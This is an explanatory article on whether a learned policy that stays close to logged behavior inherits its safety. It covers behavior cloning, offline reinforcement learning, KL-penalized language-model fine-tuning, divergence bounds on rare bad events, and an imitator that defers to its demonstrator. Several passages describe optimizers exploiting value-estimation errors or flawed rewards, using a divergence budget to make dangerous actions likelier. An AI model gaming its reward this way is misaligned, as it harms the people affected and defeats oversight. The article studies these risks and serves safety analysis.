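# Does Staying Close to Logged Behavior Keep a Learned Policy Safe?

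## Logs, learned policies and the claim that closeness means safety

Engineers train many machine-learning systems on records of people driving cars, guiding robot arms, treating patients or answering questions, so that the systems act in much the same way. They often hope that a program that stays close to the recorded behavior will be about as safe as that behavior was. This seems reasonable because if careful drivers made the recordings and hardly anyone crashed, a program that drives like them should hardly ever crash. Checking this inference requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions.

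### The basic terms

A log is a record of situations, actions and outcomes from which a program can learn. Suppose a company records 1,000 times its drivers approached a traffic light just as it turned yellow. Each entry holds the situation (speed, distance to the line, camera images), what the driver did, and what happened next. The driver braked in 900 entries and kept going in the other 100.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behavior policy is whatever produced the logged actions. Here it is the company's drivers as a group, who brake with probability 0.9. If an assistance system had been steering and a human had occasionally taken the wheel, the behavior policy would be the two of them combined. A demonstrator is a person or system whose actions engineers record in order to imitate them.

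Behavior cloning means training a policy to predict the logged action from the logged situation. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a report on experiments in a driving simulator, explains that cloning is appealing because it turns a hard control problem into ordinary supervised learning. A policy cloned from the yellow-light log brakes about nine times in ten. Training doesn't use outcomes, so an entry in which the driver ran the light and hit someone counts as much as any other.

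Offline reinforcement learning uses outcomes by adding a reward, a numerical score, and searching for a policy that scores well, using only a fixed log and no new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. The log consists of patients' treatment histories, the actions are the physicians' choices, and nobody would test a partly trained policy on patients. The purpose is to learn a policy that may treat a patient differently from how the physicians did, but the log does not contain what would have happened under that different treatment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arranges the methods on a spectrum from copying the behavior policy exactly to departing from it without restriction.

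The support is the set of situations and actions that have a non-zero probability of appearing in the log. At the yellow light, braking and driving on are both in the support, but swerving onto the sidewalk is not, because no driver did it. When the log is finite, the edge of the support is uncertain, because an action missing from 1,000 entries may be one that drivers take very rarely or never.

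Pessimism means assigning low value to actions and situations that the log does not cover. Without it, a training program may mistakenly estimate a high value for swerving. Levine and colleagues point out that a policy able to exploit such an error will learn to do so, because no trial corrects it. One algorithm used in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from an action's value, where n is the number of times the log contains that action in that situation. An action with 100 entries therefore loses a tenth as much value as an action with one.

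KL divergence puts a number on how far apart two policies are. It is the average log-ratio between their probabilities, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For a learned policy π and a behavior policy β in situation s, with the sum running over the actions a:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a|s) · ln[ π(a|s) / β(a|s) ]

If the learned policy π brakes with probability 0.8 where the drivers' policy β brakes with probability 0.9, KL(π‖β) is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.037, so the measure is not symmetric. If the drivers never swerve, KL(π‖β) is infinite when π gives swerving any probability, while KL(β‖π) can stay tiny. Safety arguments therefore usually use KL(π‖β).

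### Three meanings of closeness

Saying that a policy "stays close to the data" may mean that it matches the logged actions. Engineers check this by measuring the policy's prediction error on log entries held out from training. Behavior cloning trains only for this match, while some offline methods add a cloning term to their objective, such as TD3+BC, which Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) list in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or planned paths, matching means being a small distance from the logged action. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out that geometric similarity to an expert's path does not establish that an action is safe in the same traffic. For example, driving half a meter to the right of the expert's path is a trivial error on an empty road but a serious one beside a cyclist.

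Closeness can also mean staying within the support of the logged behavior. The policy may then take any action in the log, however rare, with any frequency. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a method on this freedom. Levine and colleagues measure this kind of closeness by adding up the probability that the learned policy puts on actions whose logged probability falls below a small threshold.

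Closeness may also mean that training penalizes the policy for diverging from a fixed reference model. Training then maximizes reward minus α times the KL divergence, where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is weaker than a limit on divergence, because the policy will still diverge if it gains enough reward by doing so.

These notions disagree even in the toy example, as three policies for the yellow light show:

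| Policy | Largest change in any action's probability | Inside the support? | KL divergence from the drivers, learned policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes 80% of the time, drives on 20% | 0.10 | Yes | 0.044 nats |
| Always drives on | 0.90 | Yes | 2.30 nats |
| Copies the drivers, but swerves once in 1,000 times | 0.001 | No | Infinite |

The policy that swerves would look superb on a test of prediction accuracy. The policy that runs every yellow light never leaves the support.

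Levine and colleagues prefer support constraints to KL constraints for performance, and their examples are persuasive. If the behavior policy acts uniformly at random, every action is in the log and a learner could safely settle on the best one, yet a KL constraint forces it to stay partly random. In a second example, set in a one-dimensional world, the behavior policy strongly prefers stepping left and so seldom reaches the goal. The learner can recover the best route under a support constraint but not under a distribution constraint. The preference for support constraints is much less clear for safety. An action may have been harmless in the log because drivers took it rarely and chose suitable moments, but a support constraint alone lets the policy take it every time.

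### What safe means, and who makes the claim

Here, a policy is safe if a specific bad event is unlikely once the policy runs alone, even if the policy is slow, rude or useless. The event has to be specific, such as "the car hits a pedestrian" or "the model gives a user instructions for a poison", because staying close to a demonstrator can at most preserve the demonstrator's record on particular events. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) take an event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time and bound its probability under the imitator. If the event is dangerous, they call the imitator relatively safe. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) likewise trust their demonstrators only to avoid particular bad outcomes.

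Tesla's *Article 39* is the evidence page for the company's request to have its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), approved in Europe. It reports that major collisions are 40 to 69 percent rarer, depending on the type of road, with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. A human driver was supervising throughout, and Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low rates. The figures therefore describe the car and driver together and don't show how often the network would crash by itself.

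In its strongest form, the claim is that if a specific bad event was very rare in the logged behavior and a learned policy stays close to the log, then the event will be very rare when the policy runs alone.

Offline reinforcement learning researchers come nearest to asserting outright that closeness means safety. Li and colleagues describe their field's methods as "intrinsically safe when data are safe" and prove a theorem to that effect, under conditions on the log and the degree of pessimism. Lim and colleagues construct a behavior policy that they assume stays among safe states, then use it as a "structural safety constraint" on what the program learns. But they warn that the usual closeness constraints "do not imply safety", because an ordinary log may well contain unsafe states. The two papers conflict less than their wording suggests, since both need a log free of unsafe states. Whether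 the claim is sound in a given case therefore depends mostly on the quality of the log.

Among builders of driving systems, the claim appears more as an engineering habit. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes pretraining on logged human driving as the de facto first stage of training an end-to-end system, a single network that turns raw sensor input into driving commands. The camera logs used are on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours. Tesla states that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach, and reports that Waymo tried such tools and found their safeguards insufficient. Waymo runs a separate validation layer that checks every path its driving software proposes, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous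 Miles* (2026).

Robotics provides some direct evidence that departing from logged behavior is dangerous. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and trained a small module to choose the random noise from which the model generates those movements. When the noise drifted far from the distribution used in pretraining, simulated robots coped, but on real robots the drift coincided with unsafe motions and emergency stops. This result does not show that a robot that stays close is safe, and other robotics research denies that closeness guarantees safety. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) acknowledges that even a well-trained VLA policy "cannot guarantee safe execution" by reproducing its demonstrations. For cars, *A Survey on End-to-End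 Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) concludes that imitation supplies a strong prior over normal driving but cannot by itself enforce safety over long stretches once conditions shift.

Developers of language models rely on the claim when they penalize a model for diverging from its reference model during fine-tuning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the model near the region where its learned reward is reliable and its language reasonable. The safety argument goes further. As Cohen and colleagues describe it before attacking it, an outcome that is very unlikely under the reference model should remain very unlikely after fine-tuning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and points to recent large-scale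 training that omits it.

### The three premises

The claim holds only if three premises hold:

1. The learned policy is close enough to the log.
2. The log fairly represents what was done and what followed.
3. The conditions that made the logged behavior safe will still hold in use.

A little bookkeeping shows why all of them are necessary. Take one event, a collision at a yellow light, and write p₀ for its rate in the log. Let p₁ be the rate that the learned policy would have if the world worked exactly as the log depicts it, p₂ its rate in the world as it really was while the company recorded, and p₃ its rate in use, alone. Then, trivially,

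p₃ = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + (p₃ − p₂)

and each bracket belongs to one premise, in the order of the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log shows 1 collision per 10,000 approaches. Imperfect copying adds 1. Somebody had deleted most of the crash entries, and putting that right adds 8. A safety operator used to hit the brake in bad moments and no longer sits in the car, which adds 40. The policy collides 50 times per 10,000 approaches, and a measurement of closeness to the log, however precise, bears only on the first addition.

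How close a policy must stay to logged behavior depends on how rare unsafe events must be and how long the policy runs. Prediction error on the log is a poor guide to whether a policy is close enough, because low error on held-back entries is necessary but not sufficient. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* explains that training reduces error in situations the expert visited, but in use the policy's own small errors carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where they can compound.

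The usual ways of collecting logs favor success, so a log may not be a fair record. Li and colleagues observe that data in robotics and health care come from qualified policies or are collected under an intervention mechanism that prevents catastrophes. In driving, according to *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, successful maneuvers are abundant while failures and recoveries are scarce. Logs can also misrepresent the events they contain. A log may attribute an operator's rescue to the system, or a driver may have braked for a siren that no sensor recorded.

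Even when every log entry is accurate, a policy can be used in conditions that differ from those in which the log was recorded. Waymo argues that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that humans "might unconsciously smooth over". The company has an interest in saying so because it sells driverless rides, but the mechanism is plausible. A supervising driver also decides where and when to switch the system on. Tesla acknowledges that this choice may introduce selection effects into its comparison, and that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. If drivers tend to use the system on easier trips, its record depends partly on their judgment, which would be missing when a policy has to drive every trip alone.

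## How much safety a measured closeness guarantees

Suppose for now that the log is accurate and that the policy will run in the same conditions the company recorded. The remaining question is whether the policy is close enough to the log, and we can answer much of it mathematically. An episode is one complete run, such as a single drive or conversation. Let q be the probability that a particular bad event happens during an episode under the behavior policy, and let p be its probability under the learned policy. We want to know how large p can be, given a measured distance between the two policies.

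The guarantee depends heavily on how one measures distance. If q is one in a million, a distance that sounds small can allow p to be as high as one in 100,000 under one measure and three in four under another.

### Four bounds

The derivations all sort the possible episodes into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. The learned policy gives these groups probabilities p and 1−p, and the behavior policy gives them q and 1−q. Sorting discards detail, so it can't increase the distance between two distributions (this is the data-processing inequality). The distance between the two pairs of probabilities is therefore at most the distance between the policies, which limits how large p can be for a given q.

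Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. The bound follows from the definition. At a distance d,

p ≤ q + d

For a KL divergence KL(π‖β) of at most K nats, the two-pile version is

p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln[(1−p)/(1−q)] ≤ K

This has no neat solution for p, but trial and error finds the value quickly. With q at one in a million and K at 1 nat, p = 0.0951 makes the first term 1.09 and the second −0.09, which add up to the full 1 nat allowed.

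Chi-squared divergence adds up (π−β)²/β over all episodes, where π and β are the probabilities that the two policies give to an episode. With two piles the sum is (p−q)²/q + (p−q)²/(1−q), which simplifies to (p−q)²/[q(1−q)]. Rearranging gives

p ≤ q + √(χ²·q(1−q))

A cap on the probability ratio requires that no episode be more than c times as likely under the learned policy as under the behavior policy. Adding up the bad episodes gives

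p ≤ c·q

The table works these out for a one-in-a-million event and for an event a thousand times rarer.

| Distance over a whole episode | Largest p when q is one in a million | Largest p when q is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| KL 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| Chi-squared 1 | 0.10% | 0.0032% |
| Ratio cap 10 | 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.000001% (one in 100 million) |

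None of these figures can be tightened. A policy reaches the KL and chi-squared limits exactly if it multiplies the probability of every bad episode by p/q and reduces the probabilities of all other episodes proportionally. Whether a real policy could do this depends on how much control it has over the event. A policy fully controls whether it writes instructions for a poison, but a collision usually also depends on where another car is.

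*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, proves a general version for KL, chi-squared and similar divergences. The worst-case probability depends only on q, the choice of divergence and the size of the budget, not on the kind of event or the number of possible actions. Under these divergences, an event with q = 0 keeps probability zero. This isn't true of total variation, so a policy within 0.01 of the drivers in total variation may, in 1% of episodes, do something that no driver ever does.

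### Rarity buys little under KL

A policy within 1 nat of the logged behavior can raise the probability of a bad event from one in a million to 9.5%, which surprises people because 1 nat sounds small. KL is the average, over the learned policy's episodes, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. A 95,000-fold increase in the event's probability has a logarithm of only about 11.5 nats, and that value enters the average only in the 9.5% of episodes where the event happens. Making the event certain takes a KL of at least ln(1/q), where q is the event's probability under the logged behavior. That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion event.

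The same calculation gives the q or the budget needed to keep p below a chosen limit. For a budget of 1 nat to guarantee that p stays below 1%, q would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no log could establish that q is that small. If q is one in a million, guaranteeing that p is at most ten times q requires a budget of 0.000014 nats for the whole episode.

Some safety arguments replace the two-pile formula with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2). This bound is correct but loose for rare events. At a KL of 0.01 nats, it allows p to reach 7%, while the two-pile formula allows only 0.16%.

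Total variation does not account for how rare an action is under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an optimizer maximizing reward under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. When the reward is flawed and maximizing it is dangerous, the optimizer uses the full limit to make dangerous actions more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy demonstrator.

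### What a ratio cap adds

A ratio cap is the only one of the four bounds that limits p to a fixed multiple of q. Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model drafts n answers and a scoring program picks one, has such a cap built in. The chosen answer can be bad only if at least one of the n drafts was bad, so p is at most n·q. With 16 drafts and q at one in a million, p is at most 16 in a million.

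*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling. It implies a KL of at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 drafts. A reviewer who knew only that number would have to allow for a p of 17%. Both calculations are for the same policy, but the second starts from less information.

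Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergences, a family that connects three of the measures here. Each divergence in the family has a number called its order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1+χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a small cap on the ratio guarantees a small chi-squared and a small KL, but a small KL doesn't limit the largest ratio.

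Engineers can also impose a cap. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy assumed to be safe, clips the new policy's likelihood ratio to it at a chosen bound, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Rescaling raises the cap. If clipping leaves a total probability of 0.8, dividing by 0.8 turns a cap of 10 into 12.5. The method chooses its bound using calibration data, so its guarantee doesn't depend on c·q, but anyone using c·q needs the cap after rescaling.

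Sometimes a KL figure can do the work of a cap. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a bound that, written in nats, is

p ≤ e^((1+ε)K)·q + δ

Here δ is the chance that the log-ratio between the two models, on an answer drawn from the new one, differs from its average by more than a fraction ε of that average. If the log-ratio hardly varies, 1 nat multiplies q by only about 3. In the worst case from the table, the log-ratio is about 11.5 in one episode in ten and slightly negative in the rest. It is never near its average of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to be useful for an event with a probability of one in a million, δ also has to be around one in a million. Showing that by sampling takes about three million episodes with no deviation larger than ε allows.

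These bounds cover how often an event happens, but they may not limit the average harm, because a rare event can be arbitrarily severe. Zhang and colleagues recall that for any heavy-tailed quantity and any KL limit, however small, some distribution within the limit has as large an average as one likes. They apply this to reward scores, but the same arithmetic works for damage. Suppose that under the behavior policy the damage exceeds x with probability e^(−√x), which makes the average damage 2. A policy within 0.01 nats of the behavior policy can cause damage of 100 million once in a million episodes, which alone adds 100 to the average. Damage of 10 billion once in ten million episodes is also within the limit and adds 1,000. A limit on chi-squared divergence would stop this growth, which is one reason some researchers train with chi-squared or Rényi penalties.

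### Per step or per episode

The distances in the table are for whole episodes. Developers often report an average per step instead. A step is one action or, for a language model, one token (a word or part of a word).

The KL divergence of an episode is the expected sum of the KL divergences of its steps. This is because the probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. A policy that diverges by 0.01 nats per step therefore diverges by 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Someone who mistook the 0.01 for an episode total would conclude that p is at most 0.16%, when the true limit is 76%.

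*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning changes in a language model token by token, proves this sum rule and applies it to a mixture of two models. The mixture uses the first model's token probabilities but switches to the second's when the two diverge by more than a threshold. Over a whole sequence, the mixture's divergence from the second model is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens where it doesn't switch. This bound can be far too high because two closely related models typically differ by much less than the threshold, so the sum of measured per-token divergences is better evidence.

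The sum rule takes its expectation over situations that the learned policy reaches, so averaging the per-step KL over logged situations gives a different quantity. If the policy drifts onto roads that the log barely covers and behaves strangely there, the logged average will miss most of the divergence.

The other measures accumulate too, and mostly faster:

- A total variation of 0.01 per step can come to almost 1 over 1,000 steps, which guarantees nothing.
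- A chi-squared of 0.01 per step compounds like interest to about 21,000, and p can reach 14%.
- A ratio cap of 1.01 per step compounds to about 21,000 as well, and p can reach 2.1%.

Research on language models generally uses the episode total. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) defines its KL between distributions over whole sequences and notes that practitioners commonly estimate it by summing token-level terms. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, sets its budget over the entire output and requires that limit to hold for every prompt.

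*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model, for the sequence-level and token-level versions of the penalty. The sequence-level version penalizes each token for its own divergence and that of all the tokens after it, while the token-level version penalizes it only for its own. So a token-level penalty does little to discourage a token that looks harmless but leads to text where the model will diverge a lot.

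Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in total KL. They illustrate why with a budget of 10 nats, which lets a policy do in every episode anything that the reference model does once in 22,000 episodes, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. In their experiments, policies used most of such a budget in the first few responses.

### Which policy comes first

KL(β‖π) averages the log-ratio over the actions of the behavior policy β, so it can stay tiny even when the learned policy π sometimes swerves and the drivers never do. It gives little or no weight to actions that β rarely or never takes, and those are the actions that matter for a bad event.

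Swapping p and q in the two-pile formula shows how much protection disappears. If KL(β‖π) is at most K and q is tiny, the bound becomes approximately

p ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

In this direction, a limit of 1 nat allows the learned policy to produce the event in up to 63% of episodes, compared with 9.5% in the other direction. This bound hardly depends on how often the behavior policy produces the event, and it is still 63% when the behavior policy never does.

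Behavior cloning controls the weaker direction, because its usual training loss equals KL(β‖π) plus a constant that training can't change. A low loss on held-out data is therefore evidence about KL(β‖π), but possibly not about KL(π‖β). *A Comedy of Estimators* calls KL(policy‖reference) the "reverse" KL, which means little to someone who doesn't know which direction counts as forward. Checking which policy generated the samples for the average is safer than relying on the name.

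### Two short distances can make an infinite one

Developers often can't measure a policy's distance to the demonstrator because they have only the demonstrator's log. Instead, they train an imitation on the log and keep the final policy close to the imitation. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy with a small divergence from the imitation isn't guaranteed to be close to the demonstrator, even if the imitation is.

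Cohen and colleagues prove in two lines that, for any tolerance ε > 0, KL(π‖m) and KL(β‖m) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖β) is infinite. Here π is the learned policy, m is the imitation and β is the demonstrator.

The proof uses a single choice between acting and not acting. The demonstrator β never acts. The imitation m acts with probability p, the smaller of ε/2 and 1/2, and the policy π copies m exactly. KL(π‖m) is therefore zero, and KL(β‖m) is −ln(1−p), which is less than ε. KL(π‖β) is infinite because the policy sometimes acts and the demonstrator never does.

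The drivers at the yellow light are an example. They never swerve onto the sidewalk, and an imitation that swerves once in 1,000 times is only 0.001 nats from them, measured as KL(β‖m). A final policy allowed to diverge from that imitation by 1 nat may swerve 22% of the time. The q in the bound has to be the imitation's rate of one in 1,000, not the drivers' rate of zero.

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, but it is too coarse for rare events. Ratio caps can also be combined, by multiplying them. If the policy is within a factor of 10 of the imitation, and the imitation is within a factor of 3 of the demonstrator, then the policy is within a factor of 30 of the demonstrator. The second cap is hard to get because a low cloning loss doesn't provide one.

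### What a reviewer should ask

Suppose a developer reports that a policy is "within 0.01 nats" of safe behavior and that the bad event has a probability of one in a million. The claim has at least four readings, and they allow very different values of p:

| | 0.01 nats over the whole episode | 0.01 nats per step, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖β) | 0.16% | 76% |
| KL(β‖π) | 1.0% | 99.995% |

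A reviewer should therefore ask which divergence the developer measured, in which direction, whether the figure is per step or per episode, and what q is. A log of 1,000 episodes without a bad event shows, with 95% confidence, only that q is below about 0.3%. At that q, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the event in up to 27% of episodes, and a ratio cap of 10 allows it in up to 3%. q must also be the failure rate of the policy from which the developer measured the divergence. If that policy was an imitation of the logged behavior, finding q means running the imitation and counting its failures.

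## The best case: imitating a safe demonstrator from a complete log

The bounds on p start from a measured distance. How small training can make that distance is a separate question, which is easiest to answer when the log is complete, the demonstrator is safe, and the policy will run in the same environment where the demonstrator acted. Even under these ideal conditions, a cloned policy can drift away from the demonstrator over a long episode.

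### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned driving policy disagrees with the drivers on one in 1,000 held-out log entries. On one bend, it steers slightly wide. The car is now nearer the edge of the road than any driver's car in the log, so the log has no example of how to steer back. The policy is more likely to err here than in the middle of the lane, and another error takes the car even farther from anything in the log.

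Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an episode and ε the policy's error rate in situations that the demonstrator reaches, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the policy errs at all during the episode is at most Tε. After the first error, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every step and so at most T in total. Compared with the demonstrator, the policy's extra cost is at most

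T · Tε = T²ε

Doubling the episode length therefore quadruples the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems do behave this badly. In one of its examples, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training its input is the correct previous item, but in use its input is its own last prediction. With ε at 0.001, the paper's formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1 and 1.

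The square comes from adding up costs over the episode. A specific bad event either happens or doesn't, so it adds at most 1 to the total however long the episode lasts, and the same reasoning gives p ≤ q + Tε. To guarantee that p exceeds q by at most one in a million over 1,000 steps, the error rate must still be as low as one in a billion.

One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the policy reaches. DAgger, Ross and colleagues' algorithm, starts by cloning the demonstrator. It then repeatedly runs the clone, has the demonstrator label every situation the clone reached, adds those labels to the log and retrains. The extra cost over T steps then grows like uTε, where ε is the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterward. For example, u is small for drifting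 toward a lane marking, because a driver corrects it in a second or two, but very large for driving off a bridge. DAgger also requires someone to run a half-trained policy, whose errors have real consequences unless the training happens in a simulator.

### When the growth disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary cloning often avoids quadratic growth. For more than a decade, researchers had considered this growth unavoidable when learning from a log alone.

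An error rate of 0.001 in 1,000-step episodes could mean one error in every episode, or one episode in 1,000 that is wrong from start to finish. The T² bound has to cover the first case. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the policy and the demonstrator ever disagree during an episode. Both pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether the demonstrator or the policy is acting, and drift does not increase it. Cloning with its usual training loss controls this chance directly.

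Take a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, N candidate policies and n logged episodes. For a single bad event, their result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ q + 8·ln(2N/δ)/n

The bound doesn't depend on episode length, but it requires a lot of data for rare events. With a million candidates, 95% confidence and 10,000 episodes, p may exceed q by up to 1.4 percentage points. Reducing that excess to one in a million takes 140 million episodes. Training a neural network means choosing among far more than a million candidates.

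The result mainly requires that one of the candidates be exactly the demonstrator's policy and that each candidate use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If each step has its own parameters, the number of candidates grows rapidly with episode length, and the dependence on length returns. Quadratic growth also remains when the demonstrator acts partly at random and costs can arise at every step. Randomness matters less for a single rare event, because the extra term depends on the variance of the outcome, which is at most q. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies did no worse, relative to their demonstrators, as episodes got longer.

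Methods that query the demonstrator often beat cloning in practice, which is puzzling if cloning is this good. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers noise as an explanation. Its demonstrator has a good policy but, with probability η at each step, slips and takes a different action. The developer wants to match the good policy without the slips. From a log alone, the number of episodes this takes can grow in proportion to (1−η)^−(T+2), even if the developer knows exactly how the demonstrator slips. This factor is roughly one divided by the chance that an episode contains no slips. At a slip rate of 1%, it is about 3 for 100-step episodes and 24,000 for 1,000-step episodes.

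If a developer can query the noisy demonstrator about situations the policy reaches, the number of episodes needed grows no faster than T². In one experiment, a small language model had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that had a 20% chance of making an error at each token and wrote only wrong tokens after its first error. The query-based method of Sriraman and colleagues reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and existing methods in which the teacher scores the student's own output learned nothing from more than a million interactions.

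The table shows how many demonstration episodes a learner needs in the worst case to reach a fixed accuracy. The first three rows assume that the learner works from a log and cannot query the demonstrator, and that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates.

| Setting | Growth with episode length T |
|---|---|
| Single bad event, shared parameters | None |
| Costs at every step, deterministic demonstrator, shared parameters | T |
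| Costs at every step, random demonstrator or separate parameters | T² |
| Matching a noisy demonstrator's good policy, log only | Exponential |
| Matching a noisy demonstrator's good policy, with queries | At most T² |

The exponential data requirement applies only to developers who want a policy better than the log. Copying the demonstrator's slips as well takes no extra data, and q is then the rate at which the demonstrator causes the event, slips included. The claim that cloning averages out human mistakes needs separate evidence.

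### An imitator that asks for help

All these results assume that episodes restart, so a crashed car is replaced and a client who storms off returns for the next episode. Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, drop this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator learns in one continuous run without resets, and it can always leave a decision to the demonstrator.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. Each step then goes as follows:

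1. The imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more models.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and it takes the action with that probability.
3. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

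Suppose the imitator has kept three models of a driver at a yellow light. They assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to braking, and the remaining probability to driving on. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, so it brakes with probability 0.85 and drives on with probability 0.05. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.10. If any kept model assigns zero probability to swerving, the imitator never swerves on its own.

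The safety argument requires the true model of the demonstrator to be among those kept. While it is, the imitator's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so at each step every action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. This bound falls toward 1 as the models come to agree. The probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

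The theorem on asking says that the sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life has an expected value of at most

s = A·(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking therefore falls toward zero, although the questions may never stop entirely. The expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3)·t^(2/3). The KL divergence from the demonstrator obeys nearly the same limit, so the divergence per step vanishes while the total may keep growing.

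For an event that has a very small probability q over t steps with the demonstrator in charge, the main theorem says roughly that

p ≤ t²s/[ln(1/q)]³ + α/w

An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator therefore stays unlikely under the imitator. The event must be very unlikely for this to hold, though, because the cube of a logarithm grows slowly.

A toy example shows the gap between what the theorem guarantees and how the imitator behaves. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the employee, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the employee for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2·10⁵⁰ and the bound is informative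 only for events with q below e^(−6·10¹⁹), so the theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible but gives no usable number.

The construction itself gives a much stronger guarantee about a single bad action. If the demonstrator takes that action with probability at most b in any situation, the imitator takes it with probability at most 2b at any step, as long as the true model is among those kept. This result is probably more useful to an engineer, and it helps explain why the same design is attractive as an anchor for reward optimization.

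Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the list of models has to include the true one and that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α. The bound on p also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it. Somebody also has to answer the questions in time, which is easier at a travel agency than in a car at highway speed.

How many questions the imitator must ask is also in dispute. In a comment on Cohen's forum post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, every false model recommends the same catastrophic action and only the true model recommends something else. On each of the others, a single false model recommends a wrong action and the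 rest recommend the right one. The imitator can't tell whether the lone model is right, so it has to ask N times, and N could be astronomically large for models of a person. Cohen replied that this case is far-fetched because real observations would quickly eliminate a large share of the false models.

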